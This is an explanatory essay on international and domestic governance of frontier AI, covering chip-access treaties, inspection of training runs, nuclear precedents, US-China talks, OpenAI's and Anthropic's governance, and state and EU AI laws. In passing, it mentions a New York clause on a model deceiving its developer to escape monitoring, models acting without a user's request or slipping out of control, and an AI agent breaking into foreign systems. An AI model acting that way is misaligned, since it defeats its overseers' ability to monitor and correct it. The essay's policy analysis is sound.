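Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warned that national regulation may fail to manage AI's risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products from abroad, and accidents and attacks cross borders. A fraudster in one country can use a model from a second to rob people in a third. If the model's weights are public, the fraudster can download them without any customs check.

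A Chinese company that can't import the best American chips may still be able to rent time on them in another country's data centre. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Competition makes governments reluctant to plug the leaks alone, for the same reason that neither company in the payoff table would be careful alone.

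Strict rules in one market can have some influence abroad. Developers that want European customers may find it simplest to follow the EU's rules everywhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. But this gives the EU no influence over a military laboratory or a developer that sells only at home.

### The main designs

*International AI Institutions*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models by purpose: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating national rules, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, carrying out joint research, and spreading AI's benefits. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, had earlier grouped similar functions into four institutions. Most of the debate concerns the designs in this table.

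| Design | Older model | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific body | IPCC | Establish what experts agree on | Companies hold much of the evidence |
| Standards and inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Set common safety standards and check compliance | Persuading the countries that matter to join |
| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Research safety, or train frontier models | Members want to keep the results from rivals |
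| Chip-access treaty | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Sell advanced chips only to countries that comply | Smuggling, and China's own chip industry |

The scientific body is the easiest to set up, and the UN's panel already serves as one. Critics quoted in *International AI Institutions* point out that almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC, and that researchers who study digital technology often can't get the data they need. A scientific body can't impose limits itself, but it can give governments a common set of facts to negotiate from.

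Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor whether companies and countries meet them, and help members share in AI's benefits. The IAEA has a similar mix of tasks, and its help with nuclear medicine and power generation gives countries with no interest in bombs a reason to join. Promoting a technology while overseeing it carries some of the risk that undid the US Atomic Energy Commission, although the IAEA has never had an industry of its own to protect.

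The AI agency would grow in stages. National testing institutes would first examine the same models and compare their methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then check companies' published promises against outside testers' findings, and finally visit data centres.

A rival 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others would have the agency certify countries' regulators instead of inspecting companies. Civil aviation works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national authorities, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home authority falls short of the organization's standards. Checking a few regulators is cheaper than checking every data centre, but it would help little if a government were running the dangerous project itself.

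People use "a CERN for AI" to mean two different things. Ho and colleagues meant a laboratory for safety research that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Developers might refuse to give that access, and the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

Belfield considers a joint laboratory that would train frontier models itself. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share costs that none could easily bear alone, and frontier AI is becoming expensive enough to raise the same problem. But CERN's physics has little military use, while a frontier model is a strategic asset that a member could steal. Belfield therefore thinks a joint US-Chinese laboratory is neither feasible nor desirable, and suggests a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies. Belfield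 ranks this partnership above a private project and a single-country project on five of seven criteria, including safety, but last on feasibility. It would also do little to limit frontier AI development unless its members merged or closed their other frontier projects.

### How a chip-access treaty would work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, works partly by restricting trade. Its members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would restrict trade in the most advanced AI chips in the same way.

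AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, nearly all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The treaty would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

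Suppose a country without a frontier developer wants to import 50,000 advanced chips.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The importing country | Requires notice and a risk assessment before large training runs, secure data centres, and tests before release |
| Certification | The international agency | Compares the law, and how well officials enforce it, with the common standards |
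| Export | The supplier countries | Allow the sale and enter each chip's identity number in a registry |
| Tracking | Chipmakers, resellers and data centres | Report every transfer, so the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip |
| Inspection | The agency | Checks a random sample of chips and compares them with the data centre's usage reports |
| Suspension | The supplier countries | Stop further sales after a breach, until the country complies again |

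Certification would be the most political step. IAEA inspectors report what they find, but a board of 35 governments votes on whether a country has broken its obligations, and a government may vote to protect an ally. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by making suspension automatic after certain findings, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, unless a large majority voted to prevent it.

Inspectors can probably detect a large secret training run by checking a small random sample of a country's chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 6.4 × 10^21 operations in six months, so a secret run at California's threshold of 10^26 would need nearly 16,000 chips. If a country had moved 16,000 of its 50,000 chips to a hidden site, inspectors who asked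 to see ten at random would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Detecting a theft of 500 chips with similar confidence would take nearly 400 checks.

The chips could also help verify their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip 8,000 kilometres away would need at least 80 milliseconds. This works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key to another machine, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

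Countries that joined would get the chips and could help write the standards. A country that broke the rules would lose its supply of new chips, which matters because old ones quickly become uncompetitive. If its rivals doubled their computing power every year while its own stood still, they would have eight times as much after three years. But its existing chips would keep working, so a government that needed only one secret training run might accept the penalty.

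Chips that stop working without regular electronic permission would immediately penalize a country for breaking agreed limits. But they would also let foreigners switch off the computers that run its banks and hospitals, so many governments would refuse to buy them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a much less capable chip. Nvidia denied that any existed.

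Belfield acknowledges other drawbacks. A treaty would increase the rewards for smuggling chips, making them domestically and finding training methods that need fewer of them. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a rule that lets only some countries have advanced AI, a complaint that many states have long made about nuclear weapons.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, is far stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. It would also require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This low threshold fits the training limit, because 16 H100s would take about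 five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But many universities and ordinary companies own more than that, so inspectors would have to cover far more sites than under Belfield's plan. The draft also depends on the United States and China acting together, whereas Belfield expects an agency would probably begin with American allies and without China.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not produce its standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's declared nuclear material until the early 1970s. Inspections focused on what countries declared, a serious weakness that Iraq exploited. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some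 of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the IAEA had not inspected.

The IAEA's routine job had been to confirm that the nuclear material a country declared was still where it should be. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries now have an Additional Protocol in force, but accepting one is voluntary.

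Inspectors can detect a violation that governments then fail to stop, as happened in North Korea. After the country admitted inspectors in 1992, chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given more than a decade's warning, but no government found an acceptable way to stop the program.

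Iran kept an enrichment plant secret until an exile group revealed it in 2002. In 2015 it agreed with six powers to limit enrichment and accept unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year and later reduced the inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation, so inspectors could not account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Another war with the United States followed in 2026.

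Belfield writes that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful, contrary to critics of an "IAEA for AI" who say the original has failed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The IAEA is only part of the reason, since American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build a bomb.

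Iraq's case is a reason not to rely on a registry alone for AI. Random checks would show whether registered chips were missing, but not whether a country had smuggled in or made others. Inspectors would need intelligence about where to look and the right to visit unregistered sites. If an AI treaty copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal, a developer could finish much of a training run before the country left. The treaty could require a country to return or disable its imported chips before leaving, although this would be difficult to enforce against a determined government.

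### What an AI inspector could see

A laboratory test can settle most disputes about what uranium is for. Ordinary power reactors use uranium containing up to about 5 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a typical bomb uses about 90 per cent. An AI chip answering customers' questions, however, looks the same from the outside as one training a dangerous model.

| Fact | Can outsiders check it? | How, and where it falls short |
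|---|---|---|
| Number and location of registered chips | Mostly | Registry, random checks and timed responses; these miss chips that nobody registered |
| Large data centres | Mostly | Satellite images, building work and cooling equipment; small sites are easier to disguise |
| Power use | Yes, in total | Meters and grid records; these don't reveal the purpose |
| Size of a training run | In part | Usage logs and saved records; the developer must cooperate |
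| What a model can do | Poorly | Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out |
| Copies of a model's weights | Hardly at all | A trillion parameters can fit on one or two small drives |

A data centre with 16,000 H100s would use about 22 megawatts, including cooling, or about as much as 18,000 American homes. A spy satellite might spot it, but a government could hide it inside an industrial site, since a single steelworks can use more power. The largest clusters would be harder to hide. Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

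*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained them. The inspectors could then rerun a short stretch of the training to check that the records were genuine. This would let them measure a run without watching it, but the fingerprinting feature would first have to be built securely into the chips, and inspectors would need a protected place to see a company's most valuable secrets.

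Limits on computing power also weaken with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take about 160 of the same chips in four years. Countries would have to lower the treaty's threshold repeatedly and monitor many more buildings. Distillation is another way around the limit. Belfield admits that the scheme would be much less attractive if AI progress came to depend less on large amounts of computing power.

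The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of agreeing to limits that nobody can inspect. It opened for signature in 1972 without inspections, partly because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but American drug companies lobbied against them to protect trade secrets, and the US government rejected the draft in 2001. A treaty banning AI models with certain dangerous abilities would have the same weakness unless evaluators could work inside the organisations developing them.

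### Whether treaties change behaviour

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) carried out the broadest test of whether treaties work, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, including some that compared countries that had ratified a treaty with countries that had not. They then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis to find the overall pattern.

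Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security mostly did not. In those fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that showed promise. They also found that successful treaties seemed to work mainly by changing what governments considered normal, and less through slower legal processes.

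The finding about enforcement is weaker than it may sound. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement appear to cause compliance that would have happened anyway. An average across a whole field also hides individual successes. Measuring the effect of a security treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster is hard too, because nobody can observe the wars or accidents that would have occurred without it.

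Even so, the pattern suggests that a treaty controlling access to chips would work better than one containing only promises about safety. The chip treaty would be partly a trade agreement, and countries that broke it would lose access to chips they want.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on ozone-destroying chemicals, successfully used trade in this way. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the agreement, so staying out meant losing customers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1991, money from a special fund. Every country in the UN eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals.

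The protocol also began modestly, with a first version that only halved the use of the main chemicals over about a decade. But members could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, and the change bound them all without a new treaty. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient.

Other parts of the Montreal Protocol would be harder to copy for AI. Industry had substitutes for the banned chemicals, but frontier AI has none. Outsiders could also detect cheating by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, were rising, and a year later a team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the exposure and a Chinese crackdown.

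### Where Washington and Beijing stand

No limit on frontier AI will last long unless the United States and China both take part, and the two governments have begun to talk. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations.

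President Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to create the channel and to hold another exchange on AI in November. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It ended without a formal AI agreement. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two sides should make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to start.

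The channel is much closer to a telephone line than to a treaty. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They could draw on the convention that governments adopted within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It requires a country to report a nuclear accident that could spread radiation abroad, with details such as the time, place and likely release. An AI version could require an alert within 24 hours if an agent breaks into systems in the other country, and name an office on each side that answers at any hour.

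Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that he also warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

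According to Bessent, they did agree on one limit, that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. This is broader than a 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new limit is also nearly impossible to verify, because no satellite can show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

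### The case for expecting a patchwork

Sceptics think a comprehensive treaty is very unlikely. The American and Chinese governments each suspect the other of using safety to slow its rival down, and the United States accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

Chips are an even bigger obstacle. Belfield's treaty would let China buy advanced chips again if outsiders could verify its safeguards. But the September talks on AI did not cover export controls, and the United States has since tightened them. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to the best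 chips could still be a strong incentive for China, but that incentive will weaken as China catches up, and the United States is not currently offering such access.

*International AI Institutions* gives a broader reason for doubt. Governments increasingly prefer extending existing institutions to creating new ones, and US policy has been moving from treaties toward non-binding agreements. On this view, the likelier outcome is a patchwork of EU rules, American export controls, summit pledges, UN reports and an emergency line between two rivals. Developers could then look for gaps, and a country that had joined none of the agreements would not be bound by them.

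Supporters of a treaty reply that enemies have limited dangerous weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 1972 they agreed to limit nuclear missiles that each could count by satellite, because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. It finally accepted them in a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The two sides reached these agreements without having to trust each other, but getting from the hotline to the inspectors took 24 years. Geoffrey Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which would leave AI negotiators far less time.

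*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see more room for agreement on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity, and on crisis management. Neither government gains if a criminal's AI agent shuts down a bank, so each has a reason to warn the other. A limit on training is different because a country that cheats could gain a lead.

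Some preparations make sense whichever side is right. A chip registry would help the United States and its allies enforce their existing export controls, and Belfield points out that it would keep the option of a treaty open. Tests of Shavit's fingerprints or the timed location checks could begin in a few willing data centres. If an accident suddenly made both governments want a limit, they would already have a way to verify it.

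## How the institutions fare under commercial pressure

Any international agreement would depend on domestic institutions to carry it out, and those institutions have to restrain companies that have enormous sums at stake. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. A company with commitments this large loses heavily when a model is delayed, whether by its own board, a promise to a government or a law.

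### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it added a business in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control, and the directors had a duty to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of any investor. Investors' profits were also capped, at 100 times the original stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The crisis put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion and from which many of them stood to gain. Altman returned within five days, and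 three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. The role of money is less clear. Employees may simply have been loyal to Altman, and the directors barely explained their decision. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to halt a dangerous model, although that board would face the same staff and investors.

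Money played a much clearer part in OpenAI's restructuring, because a contract with investors tied funding to it. A 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. It completed the rest of the restructuring in October.

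OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 per cent, slightly less than Microsoft's. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, and directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI made these commitments to the attorneys general. As in the .org sale, officials with legal power over the organisation seem to have achieved what internal rules alone might not have.

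Little separates the foundation's board from the company's. All but one of the foundation's first directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Power over releases would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and designed its governance with similar dangers in mind. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds special shares that let it elect some of the directors and, over time, a majority. Investors can't override the trustees by an ordinary vote, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees'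 consent, so the arrangement protects better against a few impatient investors than against nearly all of them.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several of the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, it promised regular public risk reports, a published list of safety goals, and outside review of some of its reports.

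Anthropic said it changed its policy partly because rivals would carry on during a pause, leaving less careful developers to set the pace, and because governments had not brought in the binding rules it had hoped for. It also said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no single company could provide some of the security measures the old policy would eventually have required. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not have helped anyone, and denied that the company was giving in to the market. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models.

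Kaplan's argument partly fits the payoff table for companies A and B, where a careful company loses out if its rival races. But its care halves the harm to outsiders in that example, from $8 billion to $4 billion. The claim that stopping alone helps nobody also assumes that the rival would take over the careful company's customers and researchers and do as much damage by itself as both companies would have done together. That may be true of frontier AI, but Anthropic has not shown it.

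There is also no public evidence that investors asked for the change. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round in the same month, but the timing is only a coincidence. The later spending commitments can't have caused a decision made in February, though they would make it harder to reverse, because a company that paused would still owe the money.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" as the company prepared to list on the stock market. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

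A stock market listing will add shareholders who expect growth. It also legally requires disclosures that no safety policy had required, and one of them made the $895 billion figure public.

### How companies scored on their promises to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. Apple became the 16th company in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions for each company. Two researchers independently answered all 480 questions, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

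The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

The differences between questions are better evidence of commercial pressure. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven showed no evidence of keeping any part of their promise to protect model weights. The average score for that promise was 17 per cent, though the paper also gives 22.9 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

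A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no such models and passed automatically. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The first seven to sign averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first seven were already doing more of what the commitments required.

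Scores for the 2024 Seoul pledge are lower because researchers judged the quality of the companies' safety frameworks as well as whether they had written them. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all of them would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and named no level of ability at which development would pause. A company under commercial pressure can easily keep to a framework without such a level, because the framework seldom requires it to give anything up.

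The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a broader scorecard in December 2025. Its panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including how they assess risk and share information. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The institute's views may have shaped its choice of indicators, but Wang and colleagues found a similar order of companies using a different method.

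Defenders of voluntary pledges told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that pledges are quicker and more flexible than legislation and let officials see possible policies in action. California's use of the Seoul pledge in SB 53 supports the last point.

### What California and New York removed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the opposition of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. SB 53 followed in 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, as New York's procedure allows. She signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

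| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No | No | No |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
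| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the fine for a first violation under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

New York legislators removed the audits and whistleblower protections from the state's frontier AI bill before passing it. The text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes both as part of the original act and says the later rewriting removed them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms the earlier removal and reports one reason unrelated to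 lobbying: the office of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, believed that New York's labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

The governor's rewriting removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the fines by 90 per cent. It also narrowed the definition of an incident, which attracted less attention. The text as passed would have required a developer to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt. The New York State Senate's final text adopts California's narrower test, under which a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. A new clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.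 A developer would probably have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face under the first text, but lawyers could dispute whether the final text requires it.

Legislators won some things back. Hochul first proposed California's 15-day deadline, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and the sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline. They also obtained a new state office that can write further reporting rules. California's law does not provide for such an office, and Cooley notes that the large developers will pay for New York's. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. But the final version takes effect in January 2027, whereas the act as passed would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, in the spring of 2026.

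### Whether lobbying changed the state laws

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Several Democratic members of Congress and some prominent academics had also opposed the bill. Heavy lobbying preceded the veto but may not have caused it.

The evidence about audits is better. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, which MultiState quotes, called independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. The governor's own advisers had thus identified a policy that would have served the public, which is one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. City & State New York reports that developers were behind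 significant changes to the bill, but not which company asked for which change.

The wording of New York's AI bill suggests that industry influenced it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her draft replaced the whole bill with text that nearly matched SB 53, during intense lobbying in the states. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, said that technology and venture capital companies had tried to write their own safety laws. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the changes to the conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul could reply that companies can comply more easily when two large states have the same rules, which benefits the public as well as the companies. Only a record of who asked her office for what would show how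 much each consideration influenced the changes.

The duty to publish a safety plan survived everywhere partly because it required little change from the leading companies. The New York State Senate's final text states that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. The provisions that disappeared would have let an outsider contradict a company or prevented the company from selling something.

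### The European delay

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans, separately from general-purpose models. On 29 October 2025, Euronews reported that the European Commission was not considering pausing the act's implementation. Three weeks later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament agreed in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, 2026), six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

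| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date finally adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
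| National test programmes for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on systems that create sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay benefits companies beyond the 16 months shown in the table. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), most stand-alone systems that go on sale before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. The amendments also remove most machinery from the act's direct scope and narrow the definition of a safety component. However, they make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and give it clearer powers to inspect them.

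Digital companies' spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to figures from the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The groups' *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares eight of the Commission's proposed changes to digital laws, including privacy law, with the industry's earlier requests. Seven of the eight closely matched what large technology companies had asked for, according to The Good Lobby (2026).

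This match shows that the companies got much of what they wanted, but the Commission might have chosen the same changes for its own reasons. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and Orrick confirms that problems with those standards helped drive the delay. National leaders had also been asking for simpler rules since 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some delay was therefore likely whatever the lobbyists did. Late standards are a much weaker explanation for narrowing the definition of a safety component, since a narrower definition doesn't help anyone write a standard sooner.

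The rules for frontier models kept their timetable, although developers had the same lobbyists and money. The Commission already had a code of practice for those rules, so companies could not argue that they had nothing to follow.

### What the election money bought

In the United States, AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who writes the laws, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

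The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its main donors. The network told NOTUS (2026) that it and allied advocacy groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while election filings cited in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) showed $50.8 million. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

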